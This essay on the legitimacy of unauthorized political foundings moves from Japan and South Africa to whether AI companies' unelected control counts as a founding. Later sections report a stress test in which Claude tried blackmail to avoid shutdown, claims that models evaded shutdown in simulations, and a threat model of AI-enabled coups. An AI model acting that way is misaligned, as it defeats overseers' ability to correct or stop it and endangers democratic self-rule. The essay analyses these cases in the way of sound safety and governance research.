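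The constitution probably has a good deal more authority over the Japanese now than it had in 1947. They know where it came from and could campaign against it, and its defenders have repeatedly won enough seats to protect it. How much more authority it has is hard to say, and no single date marks the change.

### "They will accept it later"

MacArthur pushed his constitution through in a few weeks, and eighty years later crowds turn out to defend it. A founder might conclude that, if acceptance can give a political order authority, one who is sure of being accepted is perhaps entitled to go ahead without asking.

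One problem is that any founder, Bonaparte included, could predict later acceptance. Such predictions are also unreliable. Ōishi expected the Japanese to withhold their obedience, and in the mid-1950s most American observers thought Japan would soon revise the constitution. If people who knew the country well couldn't foresee what it would do with a constitution already in force, a founder's confidence is very weak evidence that people will come to accept his rule.

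Even if the founder correctly forecasts later acceptance, he has no permission now. Later acceptance counts because the people who give it could have withheld it, and they have not yet had the chance to do either. The woman who signed a contract under threat may decide to keep it once the threat is over, and her decision makes the contract binding. But it doesn't mean the man was allowed to threaten her, and he could not have defended himself at the time by saying that she would come to like the terms.

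We sometimes act on consent we only expect. Someone who uses his flatmate's milk while she is out, because he is sure she wouldn't mind, does nothing very wrong. But he is relying on what she would say *now*, he can't reach her, and he can buy more milk. If she is in the next room, he should ask her. A doctor may operate on an unconscious stranger for similar reasons, but not on a conscious one who has refused, however grateful the patient is likely to be afterward. Founders who could hold a vote are dealing with people they can ask, and the more certain they are of the answer, the less they risk by asking.

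A founder can also help make his own forecast come true. He may control the schools and newspapers, or AI systems that are good at persuading people, and a generation later his subjects may sincerely approve of him. The four tests are meant to detect this, but they concern what people do after the founding, so no founder can have passed them when he needs an excuse for taking power.

A founder can make refusal easier in advance. When MacArthur struck out the rule against amending the guaranteed freedoms, he left the Japanese able to undo more of his work. The Far Eastern Commission's plan for a review would also have helped if people had heard about it in time. Such measures improve a founding immediately, whatever people later think of it, because they make it easier to reverse.

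MacArthur's best defence is that the cabinet he overrode had no democratic mandate and wanted to keep most of a constitution that gave elected representatives little control over the army. Under Buchanan's condition, he therefore did not usurp a legitimate ruler. This defence doesn't depend on later acceptance, and it is a fairly good one for insisting on democratic principles, but a poor one for the rush and the secrecy. Japan was going to elect a new Diet in April, with women voting. MacArthur could have let its members start from several drafts, or at least postponed the election when the Far Eastern Commission asked him to, so that voters could read the existing draft first.

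## South Africa, 1993–96: founding in stages so that errors could be corrected

MacArthur's staff wrote Japan's constitution before the Japanese had elected the parliament that would debate it. South Africa's negotiators also wrote a constitution before most of the country had ever voted, but they intended it to last only until an elected assembly wrote another.

From 1948 the National Party enforced apartheid, a system of white rule and racial segregation under which most South Africans had no say in their government. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa, which later reviewed the transition, the government offered Africans political rights only in "homelands", tribal territories set apart from "white South Africa", and turned to emergency powers as resistance grew. In February 1990 the government announced that it would negotiate with the liberation movements, the largest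 of which was the African National Congress (ANC).

### Founders who admitted they had no mandate

Everyone at the talks wanted a new constitution, but they disagreed about who could write it. According to Accord's *South Africa's multi-party constitutional negotiation process* (2020), those who feared domination by a majority wanted all the parties, whatever their support among voters, to agree on a text by consensus and then put it to a referendum. The liberation movements replied that only elected representatives could write a constitution. They applied this rule to themselves as well as to the government, since nobody at the table had won a free election open to all adults.

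This was an unusual admission, since founders usually claim to speak for the people. The ANC's side also had a practical reason to make it. A contributor to *The South African Constitution in Transition* (1996) thought most people would have seen a constitution made by elites, especially with the National Party involved, as "profoundly illegitimate".

In November 1993 the parties agreed on a compromise. A coalition would govern under an interim constitution, and all adults could vote for a parliament. Its two chambers would sit together as a Constitutional Assembly and have two years to write the final constitution, which two thirds of the members had to approve. The text also had to comply with 34 Constitutional Principles the negotiators agreed on in advance, and it could not take effect until a new Constitutional Court certified that it complied.

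The principles were a promise to people who feared what an elected majority might do to them. Many set general requirements, such as universal suffrage, an independent judiciary and a bill of rights. Others protected particular interests. Employers and workers kept a right to collective bargaining, traditional leaders kept a recognized role, and the provinces were to have powers not substantially weaker than those in the interim constitution.

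The old parliament passed the interim constitution as a statute, so South Africa moved from minority rule to democracy without a break in the law. Tracing legal authority back from today's constitution, as Kelsen would, therefore leads to a parliament that black South Africans could not vote for. That parliament did authorize the negotiators in a sense, but its authorization counted for very little because the parliament had no right to rule most of the people affected.

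### The elected assembly and the public

Nearly 20 million people voted in April 1994. The ANC won a large majority but held slightly less than two thirds of the 490 seats in the Assembly, so it could not adopt a constitution alone.

The Assembly invited the public to submit proposals, and published counts of the submissions differ widely. In March 1996 the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported about 20,000 submissions by post, fax and internet, as well as petitions with nearly two million signatures. The Constitutional Court Trust's *Background to the Constitutional Assembly* gives two million submissions, which presumably counts each signature. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organization, says the Assembly distributed over four million copies of a working draft in December 1995 and January 1996 and received about 250,000 submissions in response. If the newspaper's count was right,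 most of those were probably signatures too.

Many petitioners wanted to keep Parliament in Cape Town, and they seem to have got their way. Others wanted to bring back the death penalty, which the Constitutional Court had already struck down. When time ran short, the legislators drafting the text met politely in public and then bargained in private. This fits Hudson's finding that public participation rarely changes a constitution much when parties are strong. Still, South Africans could read successive drafts while there was time to object, which Americans could not do in 1787.

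The Zulu-based Inkatha Freedom Party walked out of the Assembly. On 8 May 1996 about 86 percent of the members voted for the final text.

### The Court says no, then yes

The Court invited anyone to object, although the law did not require this. Five parties and 84 other organizations and individuals objected, and the judges heard nine days of argument in July. On 6 September they refused to certify the text.

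The Constitutional Court's judges called the draft constitution "a monumental achievement" but found that it broke the principles in several places. It gave the provinces too little power, failed to protect individual employers' right to bargain collectively, and shielded certain statutes from review by the courts. It was also too easy to amend, and the Bill of Rights was no harder to change than most other clauses, although the principles required special protection for fundamental rights.

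The Assembly revised the text and passed it again on 11 October. The Constitutional Court of South Africa approved the new version on 4 December in *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996). President Nelson Mandela signed it six days later, and it came into force in February 1997.

Neither the parties at the talks nor the parliament that enacted their agreement had the authority to found a new order, but the elected Assembly could correct most of their mistakes. It could discard anything in the interim constitution except the principles, and the judges said that the interim text, as the work of "un-mandated" parties, had "no claim to lasting legitimacy". If the Assembly broke the principles, the Court could send the text back. Voters who disliked the final constitution could elect people who would amend it.

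This system of correction had two gaps. The Assembly could not change the principles, even though nobody had elected the people who wrote them. The Court's approval was also final, so if the judges later found they had overlooked a breach, they would be "powerless to correct the mistake". Both gaps mattered less after the final constitution replaced the interim one in 1997, because the principles lost their force and Parliament could then amend the clauses they had required.

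### Ways of undoing a founding

People can undo a political order in several ways:

- Amendment changes its terms by the procedure that the order itself sets out.
- Replacement puts another order in its place. Most constitutions have no procedure for this, but Hohnerlein (2024), in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, points out that those of Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador let a constituent assembly write a new one.
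- An expiry date ends the order at a fixed time unless people choose to keep it.
- Exit means leaving, either by emigrating or by taking a territory out of the state.

The interim constitution had something close to an expiry date, since the Assembly had two years to write its replacement. The final constitution has no such deadline, no procedure for replacing it and no right for a province to secede. People who want to change it therefore have to amend it, and section 74 sets different thresholds for different parts:

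| What Parliament wants to change | Votes needed in the National Assembly (400 members) | Provinces needed in the upper house (9 in all) |
|---|---|---|
| The founding values, such as equality, the rule of law and universal suffrage | 75 percent (300) | 6 |
| The Bill of Rights | two thirds (267) | 6 |
| Other provisions | two thirds (267) | 6 if the change affects the provinces, otherwise none |

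These thresholds are demanding, but lower than those of Article V in the United States, and amendments do pass. The updated official text of the constitution (Republic of South Africa, 1996) lists five amending acts from 1997 to 1999. In 2021 the government tried to change the property clause in the Bill of Rights so that the state could take land without compensation, but it got only 204 of the 267 votes it needed.

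### The reply from reversibility

If a flatmate repaints the living room without asking, you have a right to be annoyed, but you can paint it back. If he knocks down a wall without asking, the wrong is worse, because he has also decided how you will live from then on.

A founder without authorization takes away people's say over the terms on which they will be ruled. That loss is temporary if they can change the terms later. Otherwise they and their children lose their say for good, and must live with all the founder's mistakes, including those nobody could have noticed at the time. So an unauthorized founding wrongs people less if they can undo it without unbearable hardship.

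A leveller will correctly answer that the flatmate had no more right to paint the room than to knock down the wall, but one unauthorized act can still be a worse wrong than another. Permanence probably affects the claim to rule as well, because a founder who makes his terms permanent claims authority over more people, and for longer, than one who doesn't. If so, the third premise of the levelling inference is false.

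To judge how reversible a political order is, though, we have to ask who can undo it. Bonaparte's constitution was easy to change, but only for Bonaparte. Changing a constitution also can't undo some harms, such as a death in prison under an interim government.

A promise that a political order is temporary also means little unless somebody can hold the founder to it. In South Africa the government still controlled the army and the police, while the liberation movements had the support of most of the population, and neither side could easily have governed without the other. If the National Party had tried to keep the interim constitution past its deadline, it would have faced the same resistance that had made it negotiate. Founders who could enforce an order without anyone's help, as AI holders might, could ignore such a deadline.

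### Two accounts of how to found better

The political theorist Andrew Arato thinks founding in stages is better than the alternatives. His *Conventions, Constituent Assemblies, and Round Tables* (2012) compares three democratic ways of making a constitution. A convention drafts a text while the ordinary government carries on, and usually only recommends it. A constituent assembly takes over the whole power of the people and decides for them. In the form he calls the "Round Table", the old regime and its opponents first negotiate interim rules, and an elected body then writes the final text under those rules. Arato finds versions of this form in Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Bulgaria, South Africa and Nepal.

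He also calls this method "post-sovereign", because nobody involved ever acts as "the people" with unlimited power. Sieyès's problem was that somebody has to speak for the nation before the nation has chosen anyone. In South Africa several bodies shared the job, and none could finish it alone. I-CONnect's *Time and Sequence in Changes of Constitutional Regimes* suggests that the making of the American constitution could be seen similarly, since a convention, Congress and the states all took part.

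Arato names five principles that make the method legitimate: inclusion, consensus, publicity, legality and a "veil of ignorance". The last means that people negotiate without knowing how they will fare under the rules, so they have reason to make the rules fair to everyone. South Africa met this condition only weakly, since almost everybody expected the ANC to win. That may be why the other side asked for principles that would bind the winner.

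An interim constitution can also become permanent. Hungary's parties negotiated one in 1989 but left loopholes that allowed this. In 2011 a government with a two-thirds majority used that constitution's amendment rule to impose a new one, a reform Arato describes as legal but illegitimate. He thinks South Africa did better by setting clear conditions for making the final text.

Arato admits that the method suits only countries leaving a dictatorship whose opponents are too weak for a revolution, and he says it is hard to justify where free elections are already possible. South Africa's unelected negotiators could say that there was no properly elected body to ask. People who set up their own round table in a working democracy would be bypassing an elected body.

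Joel Colón-Ríos, who pointed out with his colleagues that even a referendum depends on representatives, puts more weight on what people can do after the founding. His book *Weak Constitutionalism* ties a constitution's democratic legitimacy to how open it is to being remade. Citizens should be able to use their constituent power again by calling a constituent assembly, much as Nyberg proposes. On this view, a constitution with a bad origin can become more legitimate if the people it excluded gain the power to remake it, and even one with a good origin loses legitimacy if people are later denied that power. South Africa's final constitution falls short by this standard because only Parliament can amend it.

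Colón-Ríos has a strong reply to the levelling inference, because openness depends on what people can do now, not on any grant of authority made before the founding. But an assembly with unlimited power can be dangerous, since people who can remake everything at once can also give all power to one man. Arato notes that Venezuela's Supreme Court denied in 1999 that the new constituent assembly was sovereign, but could not stop it from acting as if it were. Arato's method guards against this danger better, although it leaves ordinary citizens with less power to start again.

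### Unelected people binding elected ones

In September 1996 eleven judges blocked a constitution that 86 percent of an elected assembly had approved, because it broke principles that unelected politicians had written. This should trouble a democrat. South Africans knew when they elected the Assembly in 1994 that the principles would bind it, but no party could offer them an Assembly without the principles.

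The National Party probably would not have given up power without guarantees, as defenders of the deal usually argue, and it may have been reasonable for the ANC to grant them. But this shows only that the deal was prudent. It doesn't show that the National Party was entitled to the guarantees, just as a kidnapper has no right to a ransom even if the hostage's family is right to pay it.

Hohnerlein's account of entrenchment gives a better way to judge the principles. An entrenched rule is harder to change than ordinary law. Hohnerlein rejects the common view that constitutions deserve this protection because they come from a broad consensus or a special popular process. He argues that ordinary laws made by majorities are democratic too, and that laws need to remain open to revision by people who disagree with them. If changing a rule takes two thirds of the votes, just over a third of the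 members can keep it in place. So entrenchment needs a justification that depends on what the rule protects. He thinks the justification is strongest for rules that keep elections fair and for rights that ensure respect for each individual, and weaker for cultural traditions and economic policy.

Many of the 34 principles pass this test. Universal suffrage, regular elections and a bill of rights protect people's ability to govern themselves later, so the negotiators limited future voters very little by insisting on them. The principles on traditional leadership and on employers' bargaining rights are harder to defend, since a democratic majority might reasonably have wanted something else. The objection therefore succeeds against part of the pact, though that part matters less now that Parliament can amend the clauses.

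### Why an order should not be too easy to undo

Letting a bare majority change everything at any time would make decisions easier to reverse, but the majority could also take the vote from people who would reverse them, as South Africa's own history shows. The constitution of 1910 protected the right of Coloured men (the official term for people of mixed ancestry) to vote in the Cape, and required two thirds of both houses of Parliament, sitting together, to remove it. In 1955 the National Party government enlarged the Senate to get the votes it needed, and the next year it took Coloured voters off the common roll, so they could not vote to reverse the decision.

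If that change had been harder to make, South Africa's political order would have been more reversible, because more people would have kept the power to undo what the government did. Entrenching the right to vote is like letting a club's members change any policy but not expel the people who voted against them. So some entrenchment follows from the reply from reversibility itself, at least for elections, free speech and the rights people need to organize.

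The same argument does not support eternity clauses, which forbid any amendment to certain provisions, as in Germany. These clauses are meant to protect the basic structure of a democracy, but Hohnerlein points out that they can leave people with no legal way to change course, and revolution is dangerous. An essay on the website Reset DOC argues that South Africa's tiered thresholds are a better way to protect that structure. Even the founding values can be amended there, but only if three quarters of the National Assembly and six provinces agree.

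### How long constitutions last

A political order that can be reversed might still be seriously flawed if it collapsed quickly, because people need some stability to plan their lives. The best evidence on this is in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton 2007), which identified 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. Countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended 82, and 192 were still in force.

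Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that only half of all constitutions last longer than nineteen years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that constitutions should expire after nineteen years, because he had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults who adopted one would be dead by then. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, count only 14 constitutions, out of more than 900, that lasted 100 years.

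Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, argue that constitutions last longer when they are inclusive, flexible and specific. An inclusive constitution is one that an elected assembly wrote or voters approved, and that gives more of the population a say. A flexible one can be amended or reinterpreted without great difficulty, and a specific one goes into detail. Their favourite example is Norway's constitution of 1814, which has 316 amendments. The American Constitution has lasted with less of all three features than their theory recommends, and they compare it to Jeanne Calment, who gave up smoking at 117, took it up again a year later and died at 122.

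Their explanation of why inclusion matters resembles Hume's point that a usurper's servants obey because none of them knows what the others are thinking. When a president ignores the constitution, each citizen would be foolish to resist alone. People who helped make the constitution are more likely to know what is in it and recognize a breach, and so to expect that others will resist too.

Their model assumes that leaders will sometimes want more power than the constitution allows. Such a leader will amend it if that is easy and may throw it out if it isn't. A flexible constitution can survive because it gives way to ambitious leaders, much as the French Senate let Bonaparte rewrite France's constitution. The statistics alone can't show whether a long-lived constitution restrained its rulers or accommodated them.

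They also can't settle what causes what, since parties that trust each other enough to include the public might have kept their constitution anyway. Ginsburg and Melton later found that formal amendment rules do little to predict how often a country amends its constitution once its past habits of amendment are taken into account. Still, the evidence doesn't support the fear that a constitution must be hard to change to last. South Africa's constitution came out of an unusually inclusive process, has been amended many times, and has been in force for more than 29 years.

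Replacing a constitution also does not always end the rule of the people in charge. By 2007 Elkins and his colleagues had counted 29 constitutions in the Dominican Republic since 1844, more than in any other country, and authoritarian rulers had governed it for most of that time.

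## AI companies in 2026: whether unelected control of AI is already a founding

South Africa's negotiators admitted that nobody had elected them to write a constitution. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, made a similar admission in November 2025. He told Anderson Cooper on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2025, *I'm deeply uncomfortable*).

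According to *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, CBS News' article on its broadcast interview, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their systems for safety, so the companies were largely left to police themselves. A clip of the interview spread again on social media in late November 2026 and restarted the argument.

An AI holder who admits that nobody elected him could add that nobody authorized the founders of existing states either, and conclude that his rule would be no worse than theirs. Amodei admitted that nobody elected him, but he asked for regulation instead of making this argument.

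### Whether anyone should have elected them

An opinion writer in Townhall, a conservative American website, defends the companies, arguing that no one elected Amodei or Altman, "and no one should have." The writer points out that the American founders distrusted democracy, so they filtered it through representatives and made it hard to pass large, divisive measures. The writer also argues that voters are poor judges of the future and that a society that voted on every invention would probably stop inventing. Entrepreneurs, on this view, answer to customers, who can refuse to buy, and to a government that regulates the effects of their products.

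This argument shares little with the levelling inference beyond its starting point and its appeal to the American founders. A leveller defends AI holders who set the terms of rule, whereas the Townhall writer says the companies need no authorization because they are not ruling anyone. The writer thinks democracy belongs "in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches." By that standard, an AI company that began to rule people would need their consent.

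The appeal to the American founders is weak. Massachusetts voters elected the delegates who ratified the Constitution in 1788, and a few more delegates voting no would have stopped it. Voters had no part, even indirectly, in choosing Dario Amodei to run Anthropic.

The market is a real check on AI companies, but it gives the wrong people a say. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to CBS News, and Amodei thinks AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If a firm buys Claude to do a clerk's work, its purchase counts as approval, though the clerk has no say in it.

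In November 2026 Amodei wrote that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely replies in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that such a process would have to start with whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour at all. He thinks Amodei, perhaps more than anyone else, has made that decision for everybody, and that people can now only suggest adjustments. He compares this to an entrepreneur developing the first nuclear weapons and being merely open to governments having a say in their use. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) also accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent.

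Lovely and Torres agree with the leveller that prior permission matters, but they also rely on the size of the danger. Lovely adds that the public is involved only after the main decision, if at all. If lack of permission were their only complaint, a leveller could reply that nobody voted for the steam engine or the Norman Conquest either. But the leveller treats differences in the size of the danger and the timing of public involvement as irrelevant, so the critics' arguments count against the levelling inference.

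Lovely's argument is weaker when he says that the public would refuse if asked. He may be right, but a prediction of how people would vote can't replace a vote, whether a critic or a founder makes it.

His complaint also doesn't show that a founding has taken place. A company whose chemical plant endangers a town without the residents' consent wrongs them, but it doesn't govern them.

### When control becomes a founding

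Suppose a family owns the only bridge into a town and sets the toll that everyone must pay to leave. The toll may be unfair, but the town council can cap it or buy the bridge. If the family starts deciding who may live in the town, and faces no consequences for ignoring the council's orders to stop, it has begun to rule.

Control of AI becomes a founding at a similar point, when three things are true together:

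1. The AI holders set basic terms for people outside the company, including people who never agreed to deal with it.
2. The holders' decisions displace those of an existing authority, such as a parliament or a court.
3. That authority can no longer override the holders by using its ordinary powers.

Setting terms for outsiders is not enough to make a company's control a founding, because any monopoly does that to some extent. Displacing an authority is not enough either, because a state may hire a company to run its prisons and still be able to cancel the contract. The most important test is whether the authority can still override the company.

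A founding can be beyond override without being irreversible. Americans could amend their Constitution after 1789, but the old Congress could no longer stop it, as it might have done in September 1787 by refusing to send the text to the states. In France, the coup passed that point in a single afternoon, when the guards cleared the hall.

By this test, AI companies in 2026 have not yet become founders, because they hold their powers under a legal order that others established. Company law allows Anthropic to exist and sell software, but not to set the terms of government. The delegates at Philadelphia also began with limited permission, and they went on to found a new government.

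### Model constitutions

Some companies already publish documents they call constitutions, which set out the values and rules they train their AI systems to follow. Anthropic published a new one, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. Its main author is Amanda Askell, whom CBS News describes as one of the company's in-house philosophers. Joe Carlsmith, another Anthropic philosopher, wrote substantial parts of it. Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky contributed, and Anthropic asked versions of Claude for comments. Anthropic warns that the legal sense of "constitution" can mislead, and says its use of the word is closer to the one in "a strong constitution", meaning a thing's basic nature.

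Anthropic worries about illegitimate concentrations of power because AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help someone seize power. The guards at Saint-Cloud, for example, could have refused. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse such help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when Anthropic makes the request.

Claude is supposed to judge whether a bid for power is legitimate by asking whether the person is using a fair method, such as winning an election, or using fraud and coercion. It should also consider whether the person is acting openly and is accountable to courts, voters and the press. These questions are closer to Buchanan's conditions than to a demand for prior authorization. Claude must also never help anyone try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, whatever the arguments for doing so.

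When a bank uses Claude to answer letters, the rules that Askell and her colleagues wrote for Claude influence the reply to a customer who never chose it. But they are closer to the rules of a service than to the founding terms of a government, and a legislature could still change them. Anthropic also does not claim a founder's authority. According to the company, its final say over Claude's oversight comes from existing laws and norms, which make it responsible for the system, and not from any special wisdom. If Anthropic defied those laws, it would lose its stated reason for being in charge.

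The document is less useful as a check on Anthropic itself. Lucien Bonaparte had to persuade guards whose values he had not shaped, but Anthropic writes Claude's rules and could train another model on different ones. It already says that the document covers its general-purpose models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it. Training can also fail. In a stress test that CBS News describes, Claude learned from a fictional company's emails that it was about to be shut down, and it tried to blackmail an employee. Anthropic says that after it made changes and repeated the test, Claude no longer did this. Claude's instruction to refuse therefore probably gives some protection against customers who want help seizing power, but rather little against Anthropic's own leaders.

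### A constitution without a people

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, raised a more basic objection in *Public Constitutional AI*, an essay he first circulated in 2024. He was writing about Anthropic's earlier, much shorter lists of principles. Abiri credits the company with making its principles public, but he objects that people cannot tell how a principle led to a particular answer and that there is no political community behind the text. Law has authority over people partly because it belongs to a community whose members make it, argue about it and interpret it through shared institutions. A company's employees can write excellent principles without providing such a community.

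Abiri wants ordinary citizens to deliberate on the principles of an AI constitution and write it themselves. He also proposes AI courts that would decide hard cases and set precedents developers could use in training.

Nobody thinks a newspaper needs a political community to have a code of conduct, and the same seems true of a chatbot that helps people plan holidays. The comparison is less convincing for the cases Abiri cares about most, where AI systems help decide who gets medical treatment or a welfare payment. People can't stop dealing with the welfare office the way they can stop reading a newspaper.

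A harder question for Abiri is which community should write the text. Claude answers people in Brazil and Norway, who share no legislature. Anyone who convened a public to write rules for a worldwide AI system would face Sieyès's problem of deciding who belongs to that public, on a larger scale. Norway could at least set rules for the systems its own courts and hospitals use, since it already has a political community to do so.

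*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI system and vote on each other's proposals online. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the popular statements into a constitution, and about half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

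The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. The company therefore can't easily argue that public involvement would make its product worse.

However, the participants could not make Anthropic adopt their text. The company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models in 2024. Lovely thinks consultations like this are little more than market research, because the companies decide whether and how to use the answers. That seems a fair description of the participants' power, though not necessarily of the researchers' motives. Unlike the delegates in Massachusetts, the 1,000 Americans could only suggest improvements to a system that Anthropic was going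 to build anyway.

Amodei has said that representative governments could one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but he would not do it now because legislatures are too slow. That is a good reason not to have a parliament revise a long technical document every few months, but it hardly justifies keeping the public from voting on a few basic principles, such as what an AI system should do when its maker asks it for help in taking power. The political theorist Hélène Landemore would give ordinary citizens more than an advisory role.

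### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, quoted Trump calling it "morally binding".

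The signing looked a little like a founding. A few people agreed on how to handle a technology that might affect everybody, and voters had no chance to reject the agreement. Judged only by the number of people in the room, it would rank below the Philadelphia Convention.

But the signatories set terms for themselves and did not change the law. Congress can still pass a stricter statute, and a company can abandon the accord without breaking any law. The delegates in 1787 intended the Constitution to replace the Articles of Confederation, and it did.

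The accord could still contribute to a founding if legislators treat it as a substitute for law. Accepting it would not take away Congress's power to legislate, but if Congress never used that power, the companies would in practice make decisions that Congress ought to make. Congress would find it harder to take those decisions back as the companies grew more powerful.

### Whether governments can still override the companies

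The best reason to deny that a founding has happened is that governments can still investigate the companies, regulate them or take them over. Lovely mentions a slide from several years ago that came to light in a lawsuit, in which Anthropic's vision for a better world was a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A few words on an old slide are weak evidence of what Anthropic wants today, but the lawsuit is good evidence that a court can still make a company's private papers public. Rogelberg reports that 38 American states had adopted rules on AI safety or transparency, although there were no federal ones. Governments have also nationalized railways and banks before.

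The companies also depend on things they cannot make for themselves. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) calls for a moratorium on new computing capacity for training the largest models until enforceable standards are in place. It points out that data centres need land, permits, water and grid connections. A county board that refuses a permit has about as much power over a data centre as the printers and legislatures of 1787 had over the convention. But a board acting alone can only send the company to the next county.

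The American government tested its power over an AI company in 2026. CBS News' *AI company Anthropic's Dario Amodei* recounts that Anthropic refused to let the Trump administration use Claude without certain limits, such as a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Trump announced that federal agencies could no longer use the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to the national supply chain. Amodei called these actions "retaliatory and punitive".

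A firm that declines to sell something is not ruling the customer, particularly when the customer can go to a competitor. The government was free to do without Claude and could punish Anthropic for refusing. It would be more plausible to read this as a company dictating terms to an army if Anthropic had been the only possible supplier and the army could not have functioned without it.

The dispute also shows why government control is only partly reassuring. A president who can make AI companies obey him might use their systems against his own citizens, and an AI-enabled coup could start in a government as easily as in a company. According to Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026), Amodei would consider some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments, because a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. He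 has an interest in saying so, since joint oversight would take years to organize and his company would keep control in the meantime. But he is right that a government's power to override a company protects citizens only if they can also override their government.

People outside the United States already have less power to override American AI companies than Americans do. A nurse in Nairobi cannot vote for the Congress that might regulate Anthropic or OpenAI. Her own government can ban their products or make rules for using them in Kenya, but it can't change how the companies train their models. She depends on foreign suppliers but is not under foreign rule, because Kenya's parliament and courts still govern her.

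Governments could also lose their power to override the companies without anyone taking it from them, because a power left unused for ten years may not work when it is needed. Officials can regulate only what they understand, and they depend on the companies for much of what they know about the most capable models. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, which he compares to food inspection. When an interviewer objected that no inspector could keep up, he answered that the evaluators could report how fast they were able to work, which could help determine a speed limit. The idea is sensible, but it depends on someone being able to enforce the limit.

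Legislatures may not have much time to act on AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning that what people do "over the next year" will have great consequences. It also cites a warning by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Nobody can check such forecasts in advance, and Wang has a product to promote. But if they are roughly right, a legislature that needs three years to pass a law might keep its full legal powers and still be unable to use them in time.

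Amodei raised another possibility in an interview while discussing a switch for turning AI off. He said a powerful enough model could evade attempts to shut it down, and that his company had seen this in simulations. If a model escaped control this way, both governments and the AI holders would have lost control, and it would be odd to call the holders founders of an order they did not control.

So the companies have not founded anything yet, although they make decisions that affect a great many people who never had a say. Several developments would change that answer:

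- A company disobeys a lawful order from a court or legislature, and the authorities cannot make it comply.
- Tax offices, hospitals and police forces come to depend so heavily on one company's systems that no government could do without them long enough to win a dispute.
- A legislature hands decisions over to the companies and keeps no practical way to take them back.
- A company becomes able to protect its data centres and staff against the state.

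Open disobedience would be the easiest of these to recognize. Dependence would be much harder, because each hospital or tax office would have its own good reasons for signing a contract, and a government might discover only when it tried to refuse a company's terms that it no longer could.

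## A seizure of power with AI: what changes when rulers no longer need other people

If every tax office and hospital relied on one company's software, that company could win a dispute with the government without threatening anybody. Its leaders, or a president who controlled its systems, might go further and abolish the government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say they think a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

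Their hypothetical case assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, as well as robots that can fully replace soldiers. They wrote in April 2025 that the systems of the time were far from this, but that many researchers thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

Some writers call a seizure of power with AI "wholly illegitimate". A leveller thinks such a seizure is no worse than past foundings, because no founder was ever authorized. The leveller would agree that the coup is illegitimate, but would say the same of the American founding in Philadelphia. So if an AI coup would be worse than past foundings, the reason must be something other than the missing authorization. The most likely reason is that the new rulers would not need other people.

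### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler who wants to collect a tax needs clerks to send the bills, police to visit those who don't pay, and workers with income to tax. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist what is going on.

Taking power also requires help, often from people who have not yet agreed to give it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh thinks soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make every soldier expect the coup to succeed, for example by announcing on the radio that the generals support it. A minority can win this way because, as Hume noticed, the others don't know what their comrades are thinking.

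The new rulers still need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one because discontent had spread through much of society, which included the soldiers.

The need for soldiers' cooperation is an unreliable check on seizures of power. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and soldiers can be deceived, as the hesitant guards at Saint-Cloud were in 1799. But military coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

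### How AI could end the need

Officers have to earn the loyalty of human soldiers, who also have consciences and families, but a developer could train AI soldiers and officials to obey one person. This might not look sinister at the time, because operators have always controlled their weapons, and a president could say that robots obeying the commander-in-chief were just following the ordinary chain of command. Davidson thinks such a robot army would violate the spirit of the American Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

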